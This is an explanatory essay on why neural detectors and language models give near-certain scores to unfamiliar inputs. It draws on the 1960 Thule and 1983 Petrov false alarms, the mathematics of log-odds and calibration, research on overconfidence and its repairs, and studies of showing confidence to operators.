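# Near-certain scores on unfamiliar inputs, and what operators should be shown

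## Scores, unfamiliar inputs and the people who read them

A detector is a trained model that decides whether an input contains a target, such as a missile in a stream of radar echoes, a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase, or a disease in a medical scan. Many detectors today are neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote. A detector outputs a score between 0 and 1, which displays often present as a probability to the operator, the person who reads it and decides what to do. The score can be a fair guide when the input resembles the training examples, but it is often just as close to 0 or 1 when the input doesn't, and the operator can't tell from the score alone which kind of input has arrived. Researchers disagree about what the operator should see instead of the score or alongside it.

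This problem is older than neural networks. Two Cold War missile-warning systems raised their highest-grade alarms, one in response to the moon and the other to sunlit clouds, and the people on duty had to decide how much to trust the machine's confidence.

### The moon over Greenland, 1960

In the autumn of 1960 the United States began operating the first station of its Ballistic Missile Early Warning System at Thule, in Greenland. Four fixed antennas, each 400 feet wide, swept two fans of radar energy across the Arctic sky. When an object crossed the fans, a computer estimated its path and predicted where it would land. On 5 October, days after the station began work, the moon rose through the lower fan and, twenty minutes later, the upper one. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the Air Defense Command's own account of the programme, records that the echoes set off alarm level five, then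 the highest, at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence headquarters in Colorado.

The designers' instructions of November 1957, as Ray summarises them, were to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects. That summary does not mention the moon, and Borning wrote in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987) that "nobody had thought about the moon." The moon is about eighty times farther away than the scanning radar's range of 2,500 nautical miles.

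Borning also wrote that the system reported a massive attack with a certainty of 99.9%, and Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, repeated the figure. The figure is doubtful, because Ray gives only the alarm level, and Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues give no percentage either in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a 1975 study for the Defense Department. A passage by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, which Ahuja (2013) quotes in *Man and Machine*, suggests that a level-five alarm *meant* a 99.9% likelihood of attack. If so, somebody had assigned 99.9% to the top level of the alarm scale, and no computer calculated it from that day's echoes. Nobody could have checked the number against experience either, since there had been no attacks to count. The popular book *Moths to the Flame* describes the same level as "quite likely". Accounts also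 differ on the size of the supposed attack. In *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U.S. Bombers to Runways*, a press report from little more than a year afterwards, the moon shows up as a single missile.

The sources agree much more closely on what the operators knew besides the alarm level. The display in Colorado was also supposed to show predicted impact areas and the minutes left until the next impact, but it showed no impacts. Both official histories give this as the reason NORAD treated the alarm as false, or at least as the circumstance in which it did so. MacKenzie adds that the operators knew the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was at the United Nations in New York, and that the system had been running for four days. Wright notes that the staff are calmly checking in some versions and close to panic in others. The official histories are closer to the calm version.

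Engineers then stopped lunar echoes from reaching the computer. Test equipment and vehicles driving near the antennas caused the next false alarms. Later ones came from satellites and their fragments, which crossed both fans as a missile would. The engineers fixed each of these problems too, but only after it had caused false alarms.

### Sunlight over Montana, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that checked alarms from the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. The satellites watched American missile fields in infrared light for the hot exhaust of a launch. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) reconstructed the geometry in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. A line from Cosmos 1382, the satellite on watch, through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have pointed at the sun. High clouds above the base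 could then have reflected far more sunlight to the sensor than clouds normally do. As sunlight reflected off one cloud after another, the computer reported one launch, then a second, and eventually five.

Forden and colleagues call this a guess, but it is consistent with the Soviet Union apparently starting to watch the same fields from a second, very different angle the next year. Petrov was more certain, saying in an interview carried by the AI Incident Database that a six-month investigation had traced the alarm to the sun's reflection in clouds. The cause therefore seems fairly well established, although the published physics is a reconstruction by outsiders.

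Unlike the Americans with the moon, the Soviet designers had considered the reflected sunlight that fooled their system. They chose a grazing line of sight so that the atmosphere would absorb it. The precaution failed near the equinox, when the sun, missile field and satellite could line up, because the sunlight reflected off clouds above most of the absorbing air. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* points out that it is hard to know whether the effect was a complete surprise, but this may have been the first such alignment since the system had started work.

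Thirty years later, Petrov described the display for BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). A large red screen showed the word "launch", and the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025), which draws on David Hoffman's history of the period, has "high reliability" instead, and no account gives a percentage.

Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alert. He expected a real American attack to be massive, not just five missiles. Other operators told him that they had registered no missiles. He also found it suspicious that the alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checking so cleanly. These reasons vary in strength. An empty radar screen was weak evidence in the first minutes, because ground radars could see a missile only once it rose above the horizon. They gave perhaps fifteen minutes' warning, compared with thirty from the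 satellites, so they would have shown nothing at first even in a real attack. Petrov put the odds of an attack at 50-50, but he telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction.

The evidence does not fully support the familiar claim that Petrov thereby prevented a nuclear war. Korducki reports that Podvig, one of the three who reconstructed the geometry, doubts that Petrov alone kept the alarm from leading to a strike.

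Neither warning system was a neural network. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes the older kind of automation that nuclear forces have used for decades, in which a machine follows if-then rules written by people and often performs badly in situations the rules did not anticipate. A neural detector gets its rules from data and fails for different reasons, but an operator who sees a reading at the top of the scale on either kind of system has to ask whether the machine has ever dealt with anything like this before.

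### From an input to a score

A neural detector receives its input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. It passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, and applies some simple function to the sums, such as replacing every negative value with zero. The outputs of the next-to-last layer are the features, h₁ to hₙ, which one can think of loosely as pieces of evidence. The last layer adds them up:

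z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The weights w set how much each feature counts for or against the target, and b is a constant. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights in every layer so that z rises on examples that contain the target and falls on the others.

The sum z can be any number, positive or negative. It is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the target is present: z = ln(p/(1−p)). To get a score p between 0 and 1, the detector turns that relation round:

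p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Log-odds of 0 give a score of 0.5, 2.2 give 0.9, 4.6 give 0.99 and 6.9 give 0.999. Each further increase of about 2.3 multiplies the odds by ten but moves the score only slightly closer to 1. On a display that rounds to whole percentages, log-odds of 6 and log-odds of 60 both appear as 100%. A score is saturated when it is so close to 0 or 1 that large differences in log-odds no longer show. Unfamiliar inputs often produce saturated scores because of how the features and weights behave away from the training data.

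The formula gives the operator a score for every input, and no score means that the input is unlike the training data. A score of 0.5 means that the weighted evidence for and against the target is equal, though people often misread it as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

### Calibration

A detector is calibrated when its scores match frequencies, so that about 90% of the inputs it scores at 0.9 contain the target. Calibration therefore depends on both the detector and the collection of inputs, and a single score can't be calibrated on its own. A calibrated detector can still be useless. If one input in a hundred contains the target, a detector that scores every input at 0.01 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish the inputs that contain the target from those that don't.

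Scores that are well calibrated over a whole collection can also be worthless on a small group within it. Suppose a detector gives 0.99 to 10,000 inputs and 9,900 of them contain the target, so the calibration is exact. Suppose also that 50 of the 100 errors came from inputs of an unfamiliar kind, and that the detector was wrong on every input of that kind to which it gave this score. It was then right on about 99.5% of the other 9,950 inputs and on none of these 50. An operator who has learned from experience that 0.99 means 99%, which is true of the collection, will be badly misled if the case on the screen is one of the 50.

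### Familiar inputs and novel ones

An input is familiar if it resembles the training data and novel, or "out-of-distribution" in the technical literature, if it does not. There is no sharp border between the two, and whether an input is novel has little to do with whether people find it strange. People know the moon well, but the Thule computer had no provision for it.

Some novel inputs are unfamiliar in almost every part, such as a photograph of a bicycle that might be given to a detector trained on chest X-rays. In a novel conjunction, each part is familiar but the parts never occurred together in training. This is harder to spot because inspecting the parts one at a time would reveal nothing unusual. For example, a baggage detector may have learned from thousands of suitcases with a laptop in them and thousands with an electric drill, but never from one in which the drill lay across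 the laptop. The 1983 alarm is roughly comparable, although that system had no training data. Its designers knew about sunlight, high clouds and the satellite's angle of view, and the trouble came from their alignment.

New combinations of objects are also unavoidable, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of kinds of object. Fifty kinds of object can make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three. No training set will contain them all, so a detector in daily use constantly encounters new combinations and gets many of them right. Designers therefore cannot treat every new combination as an emergency.

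### Alarms, base rates and reliance

If a system raises an alarm for every score above a threshold, say 0.5, there are four possible outcomes. A hit is an alarm when the target is present, and a miss is no alarm when the target is present. A false alarm is an alarm when the target is absent. The fourth outcome, no alarm when the target is absent, is the usual one and attracts no attention. Lowering the threshold turns some misses into hits but also causes more false alarms.

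The hit rate is easy to confuse with the chance that an alarm is real. Ray reports that the American radars were expected to have a 99% detection capability against a missile raid. This is a hit rate, so it means the radars would very probably detect a raid if one occurred. The chance that an alarm signals a real raid also depends on the false-alarm rate and the base rate, which is how often the target occurs among all inputs. When targets are rare, most alarms can be false even with a very good detector. The base rate of novel inputs matters in the same way for any device meant to detect them.

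Hardware faults, as well as novel inputs, can cause false alarms. In June 1980 a failed chip at NORAD put random digits into the "missiles detected" field of routine test messages, and bomber crews started their engines. According to Borning, the officers doubted the attack partly because different command posts saw different numbers.

Operators can err by following a system when it is wrong or by ignoring it when it is right. The first error is over-reliance, which human-factors research also calls automation bias. Horowitz and colleagues fear that in a crisis people would surrender their judgment to the system. The second error becomes tempting after a long run of false alarms. Petrov's instructions encouraged over-reliance, since they told him to base his decision on the computer's readings. He thought his colleagues, who unlike him had only a military education, would have passed the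 alarm on.

The false alarms of 1960 and 1983 are weak evidence that a sensible person will catch a machine's mistakes. Every alarm of a nuclear attack so far has been false, so an officer who dismissed them all without looking would have a perfect record. A test of whether operators can tell misleading scores from sound ones has to show them both kinds.

The operators in both cases had to look beyond the confidence reading for reasons to doubt the system. Borning observed that a computer system typically gives no sign that it has passed the limits of its abilities. Designers have proposed four kinds of display for these situations. A calibrated probability is a score adjusted to match observed frequencies. A novelty flag warns, separately from the score, that the input is unlike the training data. Abstention means the system withholds its prediction and hands the case to the operator. An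 ensemble disagreement display shows how much the scores of several separately trained models differ on the same input.

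## Why a detector can be almost certain about a combination it has never seen

### Adding up cues that share a cause

Adding up evidence in log-odds, as a detector's last layer does, is a sound way to combine independent pieces of evidence, but it can go badly wrong when they have a common cause. Suppose a missile-warning detector has learned three cues: a sudden bright spot, a certain infrared colour and a plume-like shape. The prior odds of a launch are even, and each cue alone justifies a score of 0.95, which means odds of 19 to 1 and log-odds of 2.94. The three cues never occurred together in the training data. When they finally do, the detector adds them:

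z = 2.944 + 2.944 + 2.944 = 8.83, so p = 0.99985

A score of 0.95 implies one error in 20 inputs, while the new score implies one in 6,860, even though the detector has seen no examples of this kind of input.

Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, so three cues at 19 to 1 give 19 × 19 × 19, or 6,859 to 1. Bayes' rule allows this multiplication only if the cues are independent once we know whether there is a launch. Suppose a single glint of sunlight off a cloud produced all three. The second and third cues were then certain to appear with the first, so they add no information, and the score should be no higher than the 0.95 for one cue. Someone who knew about the glint would return to even odds, because the glint explains the first cue too.

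The shared cause can matter even when it is extremely rare. Suppose each cue appears in 1.9% of inputs with a launch and 0.1% of inputs without one, which gives the ratio of 19. If the cues are independent, all three appear together in about seven in a million inputs with a launch and one in a billion without one. If glints produce all three cues in one in a million launch-free inputs, the correct score falls from 0.99985 to 0.87. A training set of 100,000 examples would probably not contain any such case.

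When two cues regularly appear together in the training data, the algorithm adjusts their weights jointly to avoid counting the same evidence twice. It has no examples from which to learn this correction for a combination that is missing from the data.

In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) proved a version of this for kernel models, which predict by comparing a new input with the training examples and which approximate some neural networks. They assumed that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components they share. If components A and B occurred together in training, the model's output for that pair is the sum of a value for A, a value for B and a value for the pair. The pair term lets the model fit any exception in the training data. If A and B never occurred together, there is no pair term, and the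 output is the sum of the values for A and B. With three components, any pairs that occurred in training still contribute. If the training set had included glints that produced two of the cues at a time, such a model could therefore have learned to discount them.

Lippl and Stachenfeld also report that three common kinds of image network behaved as the theory predicts on similarly structured tasks. The proof does not cover networks whose features change a lot during training. They also found that models store part of what they learn in the terms for specific training combinations, even when the models have found the right general rule. A new combination lacks those terms, so a real detector's total may well fall short of the 8.83 in the worked example. Adding is also often correct, because a real missile can show three independent signs at once, and a detector that did not add them would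 lose good evidence.

### Why training keeps raising the log-odds

Most detectors learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the score the detector gives to the correct answer. For an example that contains the target, the loss equals ln(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the log-odds. This is 0.051 at z = 2.94 and 0.00015 at z = 8.83, and it never reaches zero. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss by raising z on these examples, long after the detector has put every example on the right side of 0.5.

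The easiest way to raise z is to make all the weights larger. If training doubled the three weights in the missile detector, no decision at a threshold of 0.5 would change, but the score for a single cue would rise from 0.95 to 0.997, and the score for all three together would imply one error in 47 million. Counterexamples in the training data normally prevent this. If 5% of the training examples with a given cue contain no launch, doubling the weights adds more loss on those examples than it removes on the rest. But a large network can often identify each counterexample in the training set by some incidental detail, and then the data no longer limits the size of the weights.

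Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) measured this growth in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*. A network with several classes computes one raw output, or logit, for each class. Wei and colleagues split the list of logits into a direction, which determines the predicted class, and a length, which affects only the confidence. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The average length of the logit list kept increasing during training, both for photographs like the training images and for pictures of house numbers, a kind of image absent from the training data. In one pair of examples, the network gave both the familiar image and the novel one a score of 1.0.

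Their fix divides the logit vector by its length during training, so that only a better direction can reduce the loss. The same two images then scored 0.66 and 0.14. A pure guess among ten classes would score 0.1. For a wider test, they set a threshold that 95% of familiar images passed and counted how many novel images also passed. Averaged over six collections of novel images, this pass rate fell from 49.5% to 15.7%. On a harder task with a hundred classes, it fell only from 79.8% to 58.5%, and it barely changed for one collection of photographs of places.

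### What happens far from the training data

Larger weights raise scores everywhere. ReLU networks, whose layers replace negative sums with zero, can also give high scores to inputs far outside the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that scaling up almost any input eventually makes such a network almost certain.

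For K classes, a network usually turns its logits f₁ to f_K into scores with the softmax function:

p_k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f₁) + … + e^(f_K))

With two classes, this is the previous section's formula for a score, with z as the difference between the two logits. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Theorem 3.1 applies when no region gives two classes identical linear parts, which is a very mild condition. Then for almost any input x and any ε > 0, there is a scaling factor α and a class k such that the network's score for class k on the input αx is at least 1 − ε. As α goes to infinity, that score tends to 1.

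The proof follows the input outwards along a straight line from the origin. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one cannot re-enter it. There are finitely many regions, so the line must eventually stay in one. From that point on, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows, and the gap between the logit with the highest rate and the others grows without limit. "Almost any" excludes the lines on which two classes tie for the highest rate.

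Suppose a detector's log-odds in the last region are 0.4α − 3. At α = 10 the score is 0.73, and at α = 30 it is 0.9999, whether or not the scaled input resembles the winning class. With temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a fixed number, the score still gets this close to 1, but at a larger α. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) supports this argument with a proof that very large ReLU networks trained by gradient descent approach linear functions along every direction from the origin.

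Hein and colleagues contrast this with radial-basis networks, an older design in which each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples:

f_k(x) = Σ α_kl · e^(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

Each bump fades with the distance between the input x and the training example x_l. Far from all of them every logit is close to zero, so the K classes get nearly equal scores. Theorem 3.2 makes "far" precise. Let r be the distance to the nearest training example, and let A be the largest total difference between two classes' weights. If

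r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

then every class's score is within ε of 1/K. With two classes, γ = 1 and A = 10, a distance of 2.5 is enough to bring both scores within 0.01 of 0.5. Hein and colleagues called it a very important open problem to get a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks.

Theorem 3.1 guarantees high confidence only if the input can grow without bound, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values normally lie between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images until the network reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 1.5 for a network that classified handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then forced the pixel values back into the permitted range. The networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of these images, so overconfidence evidently persists even where the theorem does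 not guarantee it.

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that layer normalisation, which rescales the features for each input separately, keeps the logits bounded, so the limit in Theorem 3.1 does not apply to networks that use it. Batch normalisation, which rescales features using averages from the training data, does not bound the logits. Bounded logits can still be large, and log-odds of 9 are enough for a score of 0.9999. Most language models use some form of per-input normalisation, so any overconfidence in them needs a different explanation.

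### Evidence that outputs drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that networks often become less certain as inputs become stranger, the opposite of what we would expect if Theorem 3.1 described ordinary novel inputs. They trained networks on eight collections of images and text and tested them on altered or unfamiliar data, including noisy photographs, sketches of familiar objects and reviews by new writers. The more easily a simple model could tell the test data from the training data, the closer the network's outputs came to a constant, which was roughly the best answer one could give without looking at the input. For a classifier, that answer is the frequency of each class in the training data.

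Kang and colleagues attribute this to shrinking features. Training adjusts each layer to respond strongly to the patterns that the previous layer produces on training examples. A strange input produces patterns that match the weights poorly, so the signal weakens as it passes through the layers. By the last layer the features are close to zero, and the log-odds approach the constant b. They measured the shrinkage in networks trained on digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs), and proved a version of it for simplified deep ReLU networks.

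Kang and colleagues regard the constant as a cautious answer. It is if the classes are about equally common, but it is less reassuring when targets are rare. If 1% of the training examples contain a missile, the score drifts towards 0.01, which an operator would read as a confident all-clear.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because their experiments changed the input in different ways. Hein and colleagues scaled it up, while Kang and colleagues mostly degraded it, restyled it or took it from another source. Hein and colleagues' results for their digit network show some of both patterns. The network's top score averaged 0.99 on digits, 0.65 on pictures of clothing, 0.49 on grey photographs and 0.46 on noise. These averages drift in the direction Kang and colleagues describe, but they stay well above 0.1, the top score the network would have if it gave all ten classes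 equal scores. When Hein and colleagues adjusted the noise images to maximise the network's confidence, the average rose to 1.00. Like calibration figures, the lower averages can also hide a group of inputs that all score close to 1.

The size of the features seems to determine which of the two patterns occurs. If an input activates them weakly, as a blurred or heavily rotated image tends to, the output should drift towards the constant. If it activates them more strongly than the training data did, the score should saturate. Kang and colleagues found two exceptions to the drift that fit this account. Inputs altered to fool a digit classifier produced larger features than ordinary digits. Faces with speckled noise also produced larger features in a network that estimated people's ages. That network's estimates rose as the noise increased. Kang and colleagues suggest that it had learned to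 treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

New combinations of familiar cues may escape the drift for the same reason. In the missile example, each of the three cues is familiar and activates its feature at full strength. The activations don't shrink as they pass through the layers, and their sum is larger than any the detector produced for one cue alone. Handwritten letters consist of much the same strokes and loops as digits, in different arrangements, and Hein and colleagues' digit network gave them an average top score of 0.82, far above its average for clothing or photographs. This evidence is suggestive but indirect, since some letters also look like digits. Kang and colleagues did not test new combinations of familiar parts separately, so the prediction rests mainly on their mechanism. It is also an open question whether a separate novelty score would catch such inputs.

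### Repairs made during training

Since the high scores come partly from training, several groups have tried to change the training. Hein and colleagues added noise images to each batch of training examples and penalised the network for giving any class a high score on them. In a stronger version, they searched near each noise image for the variant with the highest score and trained on that one. The table gives the average top scores they reported for the CIFAR-10 network.

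| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise added | Worst-case noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs (familiar) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs (other classes) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Classrooms | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Noise adjusted to maximise confidence | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

The repair did not reduce accuracy, as the error rate was 8.9% with ordinary training and 8.4% with worst-case noise. It worked almost perfectly on noise and well on house numbers, but had no effect on photographs of other kinds of object, which share edges, textures and backgrounds with the training images. A new combination is likely to resemble the training images at least as closely as those photographs do. Theorem 3.1 still held after the repair, and scaling still brought the CIFAR-10 network to 99.9% confidence,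 although the median scaling factor rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

Rashid and colleagues instead added an extra class that means "none of these". The logit of an ordinary extra class also grows in a straight line, so another class's logit may still be larger. They therefore computed the extra class's logit from the squares of the features, with positive weights. Far from the data, a squared feature grows faster than the feature itself, so the extra class eventually has the largest logit. They proved this for ReLU networks and confirmed it on random inputs scaled by a factor of 10,000. At a threshold that 95% of familiar inputs passed, standard networks accepted at least 99.4% of these far-away inputs, and the new method accepted none.

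Few novel inputs are 10,000 times too large, so the results on ordinary novel images matter more. On those images, the pass rate fell from 51.1% to 6.0% for CIFAR-10 networks and from 77.2% to 25.9% for CIFAR-100 networks. An ordinary extra class did about as well, with pass rates of 5.7% and 27.5%. Both methods trained the extra class on 300,000 unrelated images, which probably account for most of the gain. The squares are also unlikely to help with the three-cue case. If three features appear at their usual strength, their sum and the sum of their squares are both three times what one feature would give, so the combination gives the extra class no special advantage.

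Cheon and Paik (2024), of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), propose a way to reduce overconfidence before a network sees any real data. In *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, they observed that networks with random starting weights already favour some classes with high confidence, and they argue that this bias carries over into training. They first train the network on random noise with random labels, drawing new ones at every step. The network can learn only that every label is equally likely, so its scores settle near chance. Ordinary training then starts from those weights.

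Cheon and Paik tested the warm-up on networks of two to six layers with small subsets of CIFAR-10. Confidence exceeded accuracy in networks trained without it, and the gap was generally larger for deeper networks and smaller training sets. After the warm-up, the gap across ten networks was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The warm-up also lowered confidence on images of house numbers and made the scores better at separating them from familiar photographs. The evidence is mainly significance tests, which are stronger evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is. Cheon and Paik acknowledge that the networks were small and the tasks simple.

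The work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2026. KAIST's press release, *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”*, presents the warm-up as a possible remedy for false statements by generative AI, but the 2024 experiments did not include a language model. The work's account of the cause is compatible with that of Wei and colleagues, since a network may start out too confident and then become more so as its logits grow. The doubt about the noise images also applies to novel conjunctions, because training on random noise makes a network less confident about inputs that look like noise, and an image with three familiar cues doesn't look like noise.

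### Overconfidence in current models

The image networks above date from 2018 to 2024. Many people now use language models as classifiers by asking them to choose from a list of labels, and vision-language models can classify pictures this way. Software can calculate a score from the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of each label, or the user can ask the model to state its confidence.

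*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) calculates the raw probability of a label by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, the words or pieces of words that make it up. Dividing this by the total for all permitted labels gives a normalised score, and these scores sum to 1 across the list. Suppose the model gives "weapon" a probability of 0.0098 and "no weapon" 0.0002, and puts the other 99% on answers outside the list. The normalised score for "weapon" is 0.98, and the operator can't see that nearly all the probability was on other answers. Normalising still helps on average, since normalised scores separated right from wrong answers better than raw ones in all the paper's comparisons.

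Calculated scores are still high for many wrong answers. *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026) used language models to sort pairs of Japanese sentences into three classes by how the meaning of one bears on the other. The smaller version of a model called Swallow gave 262 wrong answers with scores above 0.95, the larger version gave 96, and another small model gave 214. More than 60% of these errors involved either unstated presuppositions or pairs of sentences that looked alike although the first did not imply the second. In the second kind, the models apparently treated familiar wording as evidence for a relation that was not there. Wrong answers tended to score lower than right ones, so the scores were still of some use.

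A model's stated confidence can be a worse guide to whether it is right. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the on-device language model that Apple offers developers, which has about 3 billion parameters. On factual questions its stated confidence averaged 98.8%, and 67.9% of its answers were both confident and wrong. A randomly chosen right answer had a 0.47 chance of having higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, slightly worse than a coin toss. Three other small models did little better, at 0.47 to 0.52.

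Pandey and colleagues also asked 110 questions with false premises, for instance about a property of something that does not exist. The Apple model answered 69% of them confidently instead of declining or objecting, compared with 7% to 26% for the other three models. These questions are a rough verbal equivalent of novel conjunctions, because they combine familiar words in ways that match nothing in the world. All four models are similar in size, so the wide range suggests that this kind of error depends a good deal on how developers train a model.

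These models are far smaller than the strongest ones of late 2026, but larger models have the problem too. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of commercially available models. On average, the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy. The gap was larger on hard tasks, while on the easiest tasks the models were underconfident. Models that reason at length before answering gave more finely graded estimates.

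A model's confidence can also depend on who appears to have given the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes multiple-choice tests with four options, only one of them correct, so the confidences should have added up to 100%. The totals were between 135% and 243% when the answer seemed to come from the user, and between 198% and 315% when it seemed to come from the model itself. An operator therefore learns little from a score of 0.9 for one option without also seeing the scores for the alternatives.

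Many confident errors by models that interpret pictures begin with perception. *VL-Calibration* (2026) reviews 1,000 selected answers from vision-language models. The most common cause of wrong answers with confidence above 0.40, a fairly low threshold, was that the model had misperceived something or described a detail that was not in the picture. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which such models stated almost 100% confidence in objects that were not there.

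*VL-Calibration* also proposes a training method to make stated confidence match accuracy more closely. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) reports a test of whether a model trained this way becomes less confident when its perception, reasoning or answer gets worse. Confidence responded least to the quality of perception. The training reduced calibration error, but on two sets of picture questions it made confidence less responsive to the quality of the model's work.

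## The case for showing a calibrated probability

### Costs and context

The right response to a possible target depends partly on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. The operator usually has this information and the detector does not, which is the best argument for showing a probability instead of a bare alarm. An engineer who builds in an alarm threshold has to decide in advance, for every user and every occasion, how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss.

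With a calibrated probability p, the operator can work out the threshold. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false alarm, because the target is absent with probability 1 − p. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when the second is larger than the first, which rearranges to:

p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. A doctor who thinks a missed tumour is 99 times as bad as a needless follow-up scan should order the scan whenever p is above 0.01. If a false alarm about a nuclear attack is 999 times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.999. In the earlier missile detector example, the score of 0.95 for one familiar cue would not justify action, but the score of 0.99985 for the new combination of three cues would.

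The rule depends on p being accurate. If a single glint of sunlight produced all three cues, the correct probability is about 0.5 and the operator has made the worse mistake. The decisions that call for the most caution have thresholds that only near-certain scores can reach, and unfamiliar inputs can also produce such scores.

A probability also gives operators odds they can update with what they know from elsewhere, which an alarm alone does not. Suppose an officer has outside evidence that is ten times as likely if there is no attack as if there is one, and that is independent of what the detector measures. Under Bayes' rule, the officer divides the odds of an attack by ten, so the detector's 6,859 to 1 becomes 686 to 1. That is a probability of 0.9985, just below the threshold.

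Letting users choose when to follow a decision aid can also make decisions worse. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) describes a user whose aid is right 70% of the time. The user rejects half of its advice and finds the right answer in only 40% of those cases. The user is then right in 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55% of cases, and would do better to accept everything. This calculation assumes that the user cannot tell good advice from bad. If the aid instead displayed its probability of being right, and this was 90% in three-quarters of cases and 10% in the rest, its average accuracy would still be 70%. But a user who rejected only the 10% advice would be right in 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 40% = 77.5% of cases. Discretion therefore helps if the displayed confidence shows where the aid is less reliable than the user.

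### Pilots with an icing aid

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports the most encouraging experiment. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural-network aid to help them detect ice on the aircraft and respond to it. The aid was a version of the Smart Icing System. Deters, Dimock and Selig (2006) describe that project's network as sensing ice build-up and determining its effects on the aircraft.

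Fifteen pilots knew only that the aid was 70% reliable overall. The other fifteen saw a continually updated display of its confidence in its current advice. Spain (2009) reports in *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust* that this confidence moved between 89%, 50% and 25%.

Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The pilots who knew only the overall figure tended to follow the aid too often. Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, adds that they made twice as many errors on the main task and that their over-reliance was worst when they were busy. Both groups also had to watch for an equipment failure, which occurred once per session, and they missed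 every one. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the display did not demand extra attention. Price objects that this test could not show a difference between the groups because everyone failed it.

The experiment supports showing confidence that is accurate and that varies. McGuirl and Sarter defined system confidence as the system's accurate prediction of its own accuracy, so the pilots did not face a display that read 99% when the aid was wrong. The experiment therefore did not test whether people learn to discount inflated scores.

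In *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, a later study of weather hazards in aviation, participants who were not pilots also judged risks better with a tool that displayed probabilities along a flight path. The measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The most accurate version of the tool reduced this error by 41% compared with no tool. A version with accuracy closer to that of current forecasts reduced it by only 7%, and the users remained less well calibrated than the tool.

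### Studies that found little or no benefit

McGuirl and Sarter compared fixed and changing confidence information. Researchers who included a group with no confidence information have reported less encouraging results.

Price asked 100 young adults to choose a prescription-drug plan from a table of 15, with 45 seconds for each choice and an aid that recommended one plan. Four groups saw the aid's confidence as a number, a pie chart, a labelled scale or a cartoon face, and a fifth group was not shown it. The type of display had no effect on trust or accuracy. In one block of trials, the aid's confidence of 25%, 50% or 75% matched how often it was right. People relied on the aid more when its confidence was higher, whether or not they had a display. On a four-point scale, average reliance rose from 2.10 to 3.15 with a display and from 2.18 to 2.94 without one.

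Price analysed most results for the group without a display separately, and so mostly did not formally test its similarity to the other groups. One direct comparison of how closely reliance followed the aid's accuracy found no significant difference among the five groups, but with 20 people in each, it could have missed a modest effect. The task may also explain the result, because participants could check the table and look at other possible answers. A confidence reading should be more useful when the operator can't inspect the evidence.

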